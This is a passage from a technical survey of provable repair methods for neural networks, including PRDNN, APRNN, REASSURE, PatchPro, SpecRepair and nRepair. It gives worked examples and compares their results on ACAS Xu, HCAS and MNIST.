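They state that any network that meets this stricter demand also satisfies φ8 on the slices. That is true if all the corners of a region must receive the same advisory. Otherwise, a third advisory could win between them. Suppose the scores for "weak left", "clear of conflict" and "strong right" are 0, 10 and 1 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The lowest score wins, so both corners are correct. Halfway between them, the scores are 5, 5 and 1, and the network advises "strong right". They don't say how the tool treats regions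 whose corners must receive different advisories. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) encodes "or" conditions directly by adding integer variables to the LP, but the solving time can then grow exponentially with their number.

PRDNN repaired all ten slices in 21.2 seconds, of which the LP solver took 7. There were over 150,000 key points. Only the last layer had a solution, and for every other layer PRDNN reported that no repair existed. To measure generalisation, Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 other counterexamples to φ8, and to measure drawdown they used the same number of inputs that the original network handled correctly:

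| Method | Counterexamples still wrong | Correct inputs made wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 290 | 0 | 21.2 s |
| Fine-tuning | 216 | 650 | stopped after 78 min |
| Modified fine-tuning, last two layers | 0 | under 1% | under 3 s |

Both kinds of fine-tuning did badly on the repair set. The original network was wrong on only three of the random points drawn from the slices, while fine-tuning left 181 errors and modified fine-tuning left between 10 and 50. Violations clearly fill a tiny part of each slice, so fine-tuning had almost no faulty examples to learn from. Including known counterexamples in its training data would have made it a stronger baseline.

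PRDNN's zero drawdown is impressive, but the repaired network still violates φ8 at the 290 remaining counterexamples. The proof covers ten flat slices of a five-dimensional box, and an aircraft's situation will almost never lie exactly on one of them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their result with that of Goldberger and colleagues, who had corrected only three points of the same network after several days. The tasks differed, however, because when Goldberger and colleagues stopped their program, it was verifying the property on its whole input region, a step PRDNN does not include.

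This repair also did not use the decoupling. Changing the last layer cannot move any borders, since all the ReLUs come before it, so an ordinary network with the new last-layer weights computes the same function. The same is true of the last-layer repair in the fog experiment. In both cases, the reduction from regions to vertices made the proof possible. Decoupling was necessary for the middle layer in the fog experiment, where it reduced the drawdown from 5.9 points to 2.4, and for the inner layers of SqueezeNet.

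### The price of the proof

The LP has one unknown for every weight in the repaired layer, plus those for the norm, and a set of inequalities for every key point. With 100 lines of foggy digits, the solver needed 12.9 seconds for the last layer and 623.6 seconds for the middle layer, which has more weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try the first layer, where every neuron takes all 784 pixels as input. This omission matters because the best layer to repair can be an early one. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) compares PRDNN with a rival method and reports that PRDNN performed best on the first hidden layer in most of its tests, the opposite of the pattern in SqueezeNet.

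The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. SyReNN uses floating-point numbers, so it may misplace a vertex slightly, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest a second pass with exact fractions where this matters. Wurm points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and round the result afterwards. Since an LP solution usually lies on the boundary of what the specification permits, a small rounding error can make an output violate the specification. Tightening the output constraints slightly would leave a margin, if the LP still has a solution. In the interval example it would not, because −0.2 was the only possible value of Δ₂.

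Repairing an inner layer produces a decoupled network instead of a standard one. The two channels differ only in the repaired layer, so the extra storage is small, but the computer has to evaluate that layer and most of what follows it twice for each input. Software that expects an ordinary ReLU network, including many verifiers, would need changes. The jumps at the borders could also be a problem for a controller, because a tiny change in a sensor reading might cause a sudden change in the output. Sotoudeh and Thakur left the conversion back into a standard network to future work. Thakur's group later developed APRNN, a method that keeps the original architecture throughout, and described it in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023).

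## Repairs that hold on whole regions of inputs: APRNN, REASSURE and PatchPro

Decoupled networks allow proofs only over lines and planes, and a repair to one of their inner layers leaves a two-channel network that ordinary software can't run unchanged. Many rules cover regions with more dimensions, such as the five-dimensional box of property φ8 or the 784-dimensional box of a robustness rule for an MNIST image. Three later tools try to repair networks over such regions. APRNN changes the network's own parameters, REASSURE adds a small network that acts on one linear region, and PatchPro trains a separate patch for the neighbourhood of each failing input.

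### APRNN: holding the ReLUs still

New weights in an inner layer move the borders between linear regions, so Tao and colleagues add conditions that hold each ReLU in a chosen state on the inputs to be repaired. Their example network is

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)

y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

and the output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1.5 to −0.5. The original outputs at the two ends are 0.25 and −0.25. At both ends h₁ is on and the other two neurons are off. Let w and b be the new weight and bias of h₁, and c the new output bias. As long as the neurons keep these states, the outputs are

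y(−1.5) = −0.75w + 0.5b + c

y(−0.5) = −0.25w + 0.5b + c

Both are linear in the unknowns, and so are the conditions that keep the states fixed. For instance, h₁ stays on at x = −1.5 if −1.5w + b ≥ 0. An LP solver can therefore find the smallest change. Here it sets w = −0.4 and c = −0.2, which gives outputs of 0.1 and −0.1.

This repair covers the whole interval. If a neuron's sum has the same sign at both ends, positive or negative, it keeps that sign at every weighted average of the ends. All inputs in between therefore share one activation pattern, so the network's output follows a straight line there and checking the two ends is enough for the proof. The argument extends layer by layer to deeper networks, and to polytopes with any number of corners.

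It fails when the corners have different patterns. Suppose the output must also be at most 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Changing the weight of h₃ to 0.366 gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.40 at the ends, but 0.53 at x = 2, where h₂ turns on. The solver must also force h₂ into the same state at both ends. One solution changes the bias of h₂ from −2 to −1.5 and the weight of h₃ to 0.4. The outputs at the ends are then 0.4 and 0.25, and the output is linear between them. This repair moves the border at which h₂ turns on from x = 2 to x = 1.5, the edge of the region, whereas decoupled networks keep the borders fixed.

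APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Including the later biases doesn't make the problem harder because, with each ReLU fixed as active or inactive, only fixed weights multiply them. Tao and colleagues found that this freedom improves the repairs in practice. The LP minimises the changes to both the outputs and the parameters. The method also handles activation functions that are linear only in parts, by keeping each neuron on one of the linear pieces.

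The conditions on the ReLUs make the problem easy to solve, but they are stricter than the rule requires. If APRNN's LP has no solution, a repair may still exist with a different activation pattern, or with several patterns inside the region. A failure of the decoupled method is more conclusive, because it rules out every repair to the value weights of the chosen layer.

### The number of corners

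APRNN needs a list of the region's corners. A five-dimensional box, as in ACAS Xu, has a manageable 32 corners, but a 784-dimensional box has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Tao and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes the corners, so the running time can still grow exponentially with the dimension. They also note that no general polynomial-time method is known for converting a polytope given by inequalities into a list of its corners.

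Sampling avoids the corners but gives up the proof. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, draw random inputs from the faulty region and sort them into correct and incorrect ones. Their tool, BIRDNN, then either retrains the network to treat each incorrect sample like the nearest correct one, or searches for better weights in the neurons that behave most differently on the two groups. If a share q of the samples was correct at first, and the repair fixes a share u of the others but breaks a share v of the correct ones, the repaired network satisfies the rule with probability

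q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

With q = 0.99, u = 0.9 and v = 0.001, this is about 0.998. This is an estimate of how much of the region is now correct, and we cannot tell from it where the remaining 0.2% lies or whether it is harmless.

### REASSURE: a patch for one linear region

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li present REASSURE, a tool that repairs a network f without changing its weights. It finds the linear region A that contains a failing input and builds a patch network h that acts on A and almost nowhere else. The repaired network is f + h.

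Inside A the original network is affine, so an affine function p can correct it. REASSURE chooses the p with the smallest maximum size over A for which f + p satisfies the rule throughout A. Checking the rule at every corner of A would be enough, but the number of corners may again be enormous, so REASSURE uses a standard result about linear programs called duality. If a linear inequality holds everywhere on a polytope, adding suitable multiples of the polytope's own inequalities proves it. For example, adding three times x₁ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 1 gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. REASSURE treats the multiples as additional unknowns in the LP, so the LP's size depends on the number of inequalities, not the number of corners.

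Fu and Li illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The output must lie between 0 and 2. Only the region A in which both neurons are on breaks the rule. There f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the outputs at its four corners are:

| Corner of A | f | f with the printed patch | f with p = −f/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
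| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The patch printed in the paper, p = −½x₁ − ½x₂, corrects the corner (1, 1) but pushes the output at (0.2, 0.4) below zero. The patch p = −f/3 works at all four corners. Its largest magnitude is 1, at (1, 1), and no valid patch can have a smaller one because the output there has to fall from 3 to 2.

Adding p everywhere would change the whole network, so REASSURE also needs a switch. For each inequality aᵢx ≤ bᵢ of A, let tᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢx, which is negative when x violates the inequality. Two ReLUs turn tᵢ into a ramp:

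ReLU(γtᵢ + 1) − ReLU(γtᵢ)

The ramp equals 1 when the inequality holds and falls to 0 when x violates it by 1/γ. The number γ sets how steeply it falls. With m inequalities, the switch is

g(x) = ReLU(sum of the m ramps − m + 1)

It equals 1 on A, and 0 wherever x violates at least one inequality by 1/γ or more. The patch combines the switch with p:

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is an upper bound on |p| over all possible inputs.

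### How far the patch reaches

The bound on side effects follows from this formula. Write s = K(1 − g), so that h = ReLU(p − s) − ReLU(−p − s). For a single output, at most one of the two terms is positive, and therefore

|h| = max(|p| − s, 0)

The patch h is p shrunk towards zero by s. On A, s is 0, so h equals p. Where g is 0, s equals K, which is at least |p|, so h is 0 and the network is unchanged. In the narrow band between these two regions, h has the same sign as p and is no larger in magnitude, so the repaired output lies between f and f + p.

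With γ = 10, K = 1 and p = −f/3 (the formula for f on A, extended beyond it), the example gives:

| Input | Position | f | p | g | h | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | inside A | 2.6 | −0.867 | 1 | −0.867 | 1.733 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | on the border | 1 | −0.333 | 1 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| (0.4, 0.82) | just outside | 1.04 | −0.34 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.84) | further out | 1.08 | −0.347 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.08 |

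The repair alters some correct outputs next to A, but they remain between 0 and 2.

Fu and Li prove that this holds in general. If γ is large enough, a linear region that touches A and satisfied the rule before the repair still satisfies it afterwards, and regions that don't touch A keep exactly the same outputs. The patch cuts a region that touches A into smaller linear pieces. Each corner of a piece lies either on the border of A, where the output is f + p, or at a point where h is 0 and the output is unchanged. The outputs at the corners all satisfy the rule, so the outputs on the rest of the piece do too, because they are weighted averages of those at the corners.

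The theorem establishes that a sufficient γ exists but doesn't give its value, and Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound for γ to future work. Their proof also treats the whole patch as reaching zero at once, but with several outputs, some components can reach zero before others. A user who needs the guarantee near A should therefore run a verifier on the repaired network, which is possible because the network is still an ordinary ReLU network.

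The repaired network is continuous, unlike a decoupled one, but its output has to change by p over a distance that shrinks as γ grows. A large γ therefore creates a very steep slope, which may be little better than a jump for a controller.

When several faulty regions touch, their patches would add up on the shared borders. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first patch p₁ to all the regions together, then p₂ − p₁ to all but the first, and so on, so that each region ends up with its own correction.

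### Tests of REASSURE

The main test of region repair used HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and about 3,000 parameters. The rule required "strong right" whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Fu and Li found 87 faulty linear regions inside this three-dimensional box and repaired them with both REASSURE and PRDNN, the tool for decoupled networks. Both corrected every region they were given. The table shows accuracy on the training data, which was 97.9% on the original network's reported measure, and the share of 79 correct regions elsewhere that the repair broke:

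| Regions repaired | REASSURE accuracy | REASSURE broke | REASSURE time | PRDNN accuracy | PRDNN broke | PRDNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.0 s | 89.6% | 4% | 3.0 s |
| 20 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.2 s | 83.1% | 8% | 6.0 s |
| 50 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.8 s | 83.8% | 8% | 14.9 s |
| 87 | 97.8% | 0% | 2.5 s | 85.6% | 0% | 26.0 s |

The drawdown is far smaller than PRDNN's. The zeros in the third column are less informative than they look, because the 79 regions come from the mirror-image rule, where the intruder is on the other side, and so lie well away from the patches. The doubtful cases are the patches' immediate neighbours.

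Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so patching all 87 regions adds about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network has. Decoupling adds about 3,000 regardless of how many regions need repair.

On MNIST, Fu and Li repaired up to 100 misclassified test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, while PRDNN's repair of the same images lowered it to 96.1%. The gain probably comes entirely from the repaired images, since 100 images are one percentage point of the test set. A patch confined to one linear region does little for similar images outside it. This confinement helps when removing watermarks, where the images have nothing in common. REASSURE removed 100 watermarks and left accuracy unchanged at 96.8%, while the method of Goldberger and colleagues reduced it to 5.1%.

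For large networks, REASSURE can start the patch at an inner layer, which has fewer values than the input. Fu and Li did this for a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters and ten classes. After they repaired 50 images, accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 83.1% before the repair and 68.9% after repair with PRDNN. A patch that starts at an inner layer is local in the space of that layer's values, where two quite different photographs may be close together.

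### PatchPro: training a patch against a verifier

REASSURE repairs a property one linear region at a time, and the box around an image may overlap a vast number of these regions. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) assign one patch to the whole box instead. Their tool, PatchPro, takes a correctly classified image xᵢ and an altered copy that the network misclassifies. The box contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of xᵢ by at most r. The patch Pᵢ is a small network, in most tests a single linear layer, and PatchPro adds its output to that of the original network.

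PatchPro finds the patch by gradient descent and runs a verifier inside the training step, as earlier repair methods had done. The verifier, DeepPoly, bounds each neuron's value above and below with affine functions. From these it derives, for each wrong label, an affine upper bound on that label's score minus the right label's score, valid throughout the box. The maximum of this bound over the box is easy to compute by setting each input to the end of its range that makes the bound larger. PatchPro adds up the positive maxima and uses the total as the training loss. A loss of zero proves that no wrong label can outscore the right one anywhere in the box.

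Chi and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two labels and a box that extends 0.5 in each direction from (−0.7, 1). The patch has four weights, all 0.1 at first. DeepPoly bounds the wrong label's lead by 0.7x₁ + 0.14x₂ + 1.08 plus the patch's contribution, which makes at most 1.15, at the corner (−0.2, 1.5). One gradient step of size 0.6 changes the weights to 0.22 and −0.8 for the wrong label, and −0.02 and 1 for the right one. The bound becomes

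0.94x₁ − 1.66x₂ + 1.08

Its maximum is now about 0.06, at a different corner, (−0.2, 0.5). This is still positive, so PatchPro cuts the box in half along x₁ and computes a tighter bound for each half. The final patch in the example has these same weights, so the tighter bounds were apparently enough to complete the proof without further training.

### Which patch a new input gets

An exact test checks whether a new input lies in one of the repaired boxes. If it does, the patch for that box is active. The proof deals with each patch separately, so it may not cover an input that lies in two boxes and receives both patches.

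For an input outside all the boxes, PatchPro runs the original network and activates every patch trained on images with the predicted label. It reuses this choice for later inputs within distance r of that input, so the output for an image can depend on which images came before it. The repaired system therefore needs a program, as well as the neural network file, to store the boxes and the choices made so far.

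### What the comparison measures

Chi and colleagues compared PatchPro with the earlier tools on three MNIST classifiers. The table gives the results for the larger fully connected network, which has four hidden layers of 200 neurons and one of 32. Each tool had to repair this network on 100 altered images with r = 0.1. For PRDNN and APRNN, the researchers tried every eligible layer and reported the best result. The third column shows how many of the 100 neighbourhoods withstood a new attack with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs.

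| Tool | Listed images corrected | Neighbourhoods that withstood attack | Drawdown, points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 0% | 5.6 | 173.7 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 0% | 25.8 | 22.8 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 3,337.2 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 32.1 s |

After repair with PRDNN, APRNN or REASSURE, the attack found another misclassified image in every neighbourhood. These methods had evidently repaired only the listed images or the linear regions around them, because they cannot repair a whole box with 10²³⁶ corners. APRNN's results also varied widely between networks. With the same settings, it had a drawdown of only 0.1 points on a convolutional network but corrected none of the images on a smaller fully connected one.

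PatchPro's perfect score inside the boxes is less remarkable than it looks in the table, because its indicator detects when an input is within r of a stored image, and the label of that image is known. A program that returned the stored label would also resist every attack in the box, and the proof would be much simpler. Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with similar lookup-based approaches, but Chi and colleagues did not compare PatchPro with one.

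To be more useful than a lookup table, the patches must also protect images outside the repair set. Chi and colleagues attacked 10,000 such test images and report that between 97.2% and 98.3% withstood the attack, depending on the network, with the highest figure on the convolutional network. These figures equal the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, probably because PatchPro used each clean image to choose the patches. It activated the patches for that image's label before the attack and kept them on throughout the neighbourhood, so altering the image did not change which patches were active.

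In practice, an altered image may arrive with no clean copy before it. If the original network mistakes an altered 3 for a 5, PatchPro activates the patches for 5 and makes the error harder to undo. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate detector for altered images. When they had a repaired classifier process altered images first and keep the patch choices those images triggered, its accuracy on the clean test images dropped sharply. They call this setting extreme and rare, but an attacker could create it deliberately.

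PatchPro's proofs also cover only small networks. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and too slow to compute in deep networks, so for the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, PatchPro works on the values of the penultimate layer. It attacks the network inside each image box, records the resulting values in that layer and trains the patch on the smallest box that contains them. Other images in the image box may produce values outside the box used for training, so the repair is not proven for the whole image box. In these tests PatchPro again corrected every listed image with no drawdown, and took 5,442 seconds for 1,000 images on VGG19, a large CIFAR-10 classifier. The abstract's claim of provable repair in all cases "across multiple high-dimensional datasets" is stronger than the method described for these classifiers supports.

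PatchPro's proof for a region that is not a neighbourhood of an image comes from ACAS Xu. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 networks that violate φ2, a rule over a five-dimensional box (and one whose violations Katz and colleagues later found acceptable). They used one patch per network, as large as the network itself. The averages over the 35 networks were:

| Tool | Sampled counterexamples corrected | Other counterexamples corrected | Test inputs with a changed advisory | Time |
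|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4.2 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 540.9 s |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 s |

ART, a 2020 method, also trains against a verifier's bounds but changes the original network's weights. It did almost as well as PatchPro without doubling the number of parameters. The 85.1% for REASSURE is hard to reconcile with its small drawdown on HCAS and with its construction, which leaves distant inputs unchanged when γ is large enough. Chi and colleagues do not explain this result, but an unsuitable γ is one possible cause.

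### Bounds with the weights left unknown

PatchPro computes a bound for the current weights, adjusts the weights and computes the bound again. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, instead express the bounds on the network's outputs in terms of the new parameters. Their tool, PREPARED, takes an input polytope and an output polytope and searches for parameters that provably map the first into the second.

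A simplified version for one neuron shows how this can avoid the corners. Suppose the neuron's sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the weights are unknown and each input xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ. The largest possible value of wᵢxᵢ is the larger of lᵢwᵢ and uᵢwᵢ. A new variable tᵢ with tᵢ ≥ lᵢwᵢ and tᵢ ≥ uᵢwᵢ is an upper bound on that term, and the sum of the tᵢ is an upper bound on the neuron's sum. For an MNIST image this takes 1,568 linear inequalities, two per pixel, instead of 10²³⁶ corners. A ReLU adds two more, since a bound on its output must be at least zero and at least the bound on its sum. Any weights that satisfy all the inequalities are proven to meet the property. But the bounds may be loose, because treating each neuron separately ignores the inputs that neurons share. Tao and Thakur describe their own bounds as tight. They tested PREPARED on properties from the verification competition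 VNN-COMP, on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and on a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, and report that it was more efficient and effective than earlier editing methods.

Bounds can also be computed backward from the output. The preimage of an output set B at an inner layer is the set of values there that the later layers map into B. If y = −h₁ + h₂ must lie between −0.8 and −0.4, the preimage is the strip where h₂ is 0.4 to 0.8 less than h₁. A repair of the earlier layers then only has to bring their values into this strip. NNrepair uses activation patterns for the same purpose, but without a proof that they lie inside the preimage. In a deep network, the exact preimage can consist of exponentially many pieces, so a practical method would have to use a simpler set inside it.

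*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends provable editing from a network's outputs to its gradients, the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. Constraints on gradients can express physical laws or limit how sharply a controller reacts. The paper's tool, ProGrad, enforced constraints on gradient-based explanations for ResNet image classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

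## Repair in a loop with a verifier: ACAS Xu and after

APRNN and REASSURE use repair methods that guarantee the result is correct. Counterexample-guided repair leaves that guarantee to a separate verifier. The verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample, a repair step changes the network until it meets the property on that input and all earlier counterexamples, and the verifier searches again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample is left. Because this proof covers the whole region, the repair step can use a method that guarantees nothing by itself, such as gradient descent.

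The unfinished ACAS Xu repair by Goldberger and colleagues was an early version of this loop. Two later tools replaced its slow search for weights with gradient-based methods.

### Following φ2 through the loop

Property φ2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest (worst) of the five scores. Many networks violate φ2, including N2,1, which is used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and no time is left until the loss of vertical separation.

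Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, first turn the property into a single number, the satisfaction function. For φ2 it is

f = (highest of the other four scores) − (score of "clear of conflict")

which is negative exactly when the network violates the property. If "clear of conflict" scores 3.0 and the next highest advisory 2.8, f is −0.2. Conditions joined by "and" become a minimum and conditions joined by "or" become a maximum, so the method can also express the "or" in φ8. For φ8, f is the lowest score among the three forbidden advisories minus the lower score of the two permitted ones.

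A counterexample is now an input for which f is negative. SpecRepair uses a general-purpose optimiser to search the box for the lowest value of f. The optimiser is fast but may miss counterexamples, so a failed search does not prove that the box contains none.

The repair step continues the network's training with an extra term for each counterexample xᵢ found so far:

loss = ordinary training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(xᵢ))

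The ordinary loss keeps the network close to its old behaviour. The second part, the penalty, is zero for a counterexample that the network now handles and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1. After a round of training, SpecRepair doubles μᵢ for every counterexample that is still wrong and trains again. If f stays at −0.2 for a counterexample, its penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, and so on until it outweighs the ordinary loss.

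Once the network satisfies the property on every counterexample in the list, the optimiser searches for new ones. If it finds none, the verifier ERAN tries to prove the property. If ERAN finds a counterexample, training resumes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that ERAN typically needs to run only once. For N2,1, the loop ended with a proof. The repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on 99.1% of sampled inputs, and its scores differed from the original's by 0.22 on average.

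### Splitting the box and changing neurons

In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) use a verifier to divide the problem before repair. Their tool, nRepair, first runs DeepPoly, the verifier that PatchPro also uses, to try to prove the property on the whole box. If the proof fails, nRepair cuts the box in half and tries each half separately. It continues until it can't divide the remaining boxes any further, and many of the resulting pieces need no repair.

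For each piece that still fails, a solver supplies a counterexample. nRepair then computes how strongly each neuron's output affects the violation, and picks the neuron with the largest effect. It replaces that neuron's output z with the constant

z − η · g

where g is the gradient of the violation with respect to the neuron's output and η is the step size, 0.35 for ACAS Xu. A neuron with an output of 1.2 and a gradient of 2 would be stuck at 0.5 for every input in the piece. DeepPoly checks the piece again, and nRepair keeps adjusting neurons until the proof succeeds or it has changed 5% of them, which is 15 in an ACAS Xu network. Dong and colleagues use one counterexample at a time because they expect the counterexamples in a small piece to resemble each other.

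Each repaired piece has its own modified copy of the network, and a gate sends each input to the right copy. Repairing N2,1 took 11 pieces, with an average of 2.18 neurons changed in each copy. DeepPoly proved that the property holds on all 11. On test inputs from the property's box that the original network had handled correctly, the repaired system gave the same advisory 95.5% of the time.

Across 36 pairs of a network and a property, Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 98.46%, which is the average share of pieces repaired per network. nRepair fully repaired 32 of the 36 networks and left at least one failing piece in each of the other four. For the pieces that still fail, Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls inside one.

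The gates are essential to the method. When Dong and colleagues repaired the neighbourhood of one MNIST image and then used the modified copy for all test images, their largest network kept only 65.5% of its original accuracy on average. But the gates also make the repaired system a program that contains several networks, and its output may jump where one piece meets the next.

### Success rates and accuracy kept

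Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, the method of Goldberger and colleagues, and DL2, a 2019 tool that adds logical constraints to training but does not prove that the trained network satisfies them. They used 36 cases similar to those of Dong and colleagues, with a three-hour limit for each, and checked every result with ERAN. Because the training data is not public, they measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on sampled inputs.

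| Tool | Proved repairs, of 36 | Median accuracy | Median error in scores | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996.1 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | – | – | time limit reached |

SpecRepair and nRepair repaired almost the same number of networks, but SpecRepair preserved far more of their behaviour. Its loss function includes the original scores, while nRepair uses only which advisory is selected, so the scores of a network repaired by nRepair can differ from the originals by thousands of points. Dong and colleagues had measured a much higher agreement of 97.5% for nRepair, but they sampled their test inputs differently. nRepair was faster, with a median time about 57 times shorter.

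Every success in the table is for φ2. No tool repaired the φ7 case, the φ8 case, or a combination of five properties on N2,9. SpecRepair ran out of time on φ8. Dong and colleagues had reported a full repair of φ8 by nRepair, but in this comparison ERAN could neither confirm nor refute nRepair's result.

On image classifiers, the two tools had to make the network robust within 0.03 of an image. SpecRepair succeeded for all 100 MNIST images, and median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. nRepair succeeded for 84 images, with a median accuracy of 97.3%. SpecRepair also repaired ten groups of ten images, at a median accuracy of 93.1%, whereas nRepair repaired none. Almost five points of accuracy is a large loss for protecting ten images, and REASSURE and PatchPro later avoided it by leaving the original weights unchanged. On CIFAR-10, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 cases and accuracy rose from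 58.6% to 69.6%, probably because the original network was not fully trained and the repair included more ordinary training.

The loop's speed depends heavily on the verifier, which took up 99.98% of nRepair's running time on ACAS Xu. Verifiers have since become faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) gives tools 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which originally took days. Researchers also use such loops on controllers that act over many time steps, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses them as baselines.

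### Does the loop always end?

Each round removes the known counterexamples, but the new weights may create others. The loop could continue forever, and SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of rounds even if counterexamples remain. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when the loop must end.

They treat repair as robust optimisation, which means minimising an objective under infinitely many constraints, here one for each input in the region. The loop solves a series of easier problems with finitely many constraints, one for each counterexample on the list. If the loop ends, its result is also a minimum of the full problem, because the final weights minimise the objective under the listed constraints and the verifier has shown that they satisfy all the others. This argument assumes that each repair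 step finds at least a local minimum, which gradient training doesn't guarantee.

Their results depend on the model, the region and the kind of counterexample:

| Model and region | Counterexample returned | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, any bounded polytope | the worst one | yes |
| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, a box | the worst one, at a corner if there is a tie | yes |
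| Neural networks, bounded region | the worst one | unknown |
| Neural networks, unbounded region | the worst one | not always |
| Even a linear model on an interval | any | not always |

The worst counterexample is the one for which the satisfaction function has the lowest value. For both kinds of model in the first two rows, the output condition must also be linear.

For linear models, the proof that the loop terminates relies on the corners of the region. A linear function on a polytope is lowest at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. Once a corner is on the list, the repaired model must satisfy the property there, so that corner can't be a counterexample again. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the loop must end. A single ReLU neuron isn't linear, but it is monotonic in each input, so its lowest value in a box is also at a corner. The number of corners can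 still be far too large in practice, as it is for the box around an MNIST image.

In a network with several layers, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so the argument about corners fails. This case is unresolved, and it includes ACAS Xu properties and robustness rules.

For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues construct a network that defeats the loop. A simplified version has one input x, one parameter θ and two outputs:

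y₁ = ReLU(−θ), y₂ = ReLU(θ − x)

The rule requires y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real number x, and the objective is to minimise y₁. Without any counterexamples, θ = 0 is a solution with y₁ = 0. The verifier can then return x = 0, where both outputs are zero. Satisfying the rule there with y₁ = 0 requires θ ≥ 1. The next counterexample can be x = 1, which raises θ to 2, and so on without end. A valid repair exists at θ = −1, where y₁ is always 1. The loop never selects it and moves further from it at every step, because every finite list of counterexamples has a solution with y₁ = 0.

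If the rule covered only inputs from 0 to 10, the same loop would stop at θ = 11. The construction relies on counterexamples that grow without bound, which have no obvious counterpart in a bounded region, so the authors could not extend it to ordinary specifications. They also could not rule out that repair might continue forever in some other way.

An even simpler example shows that repair may never finish if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. A linear model computes θ − x, its output must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, and each repair minimises |θ|. The worst counterexample, x = 1, gives the correct repair, θ = 1, in one step. But many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose one returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair sets θ equal to the latest value, and the next value is a counterexample for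 that θ. θ therefore approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

This weakness seems to matter little in practice. Boetius and colleagues ran the loop on 34 ACAS Xu repairs of φ2 and on 50 groups of MNIST images, with both a verifier that stops early and one that finds the worst counterexample. Using worst counterexamples usually required fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping early was faster in most cases. A fast incomplete search before each call to the verifier saved more time on MNIST. A sequence like the one above would have to repeat a very particular pattern, though nobody has proved that it can't occur in ACAS Xu.

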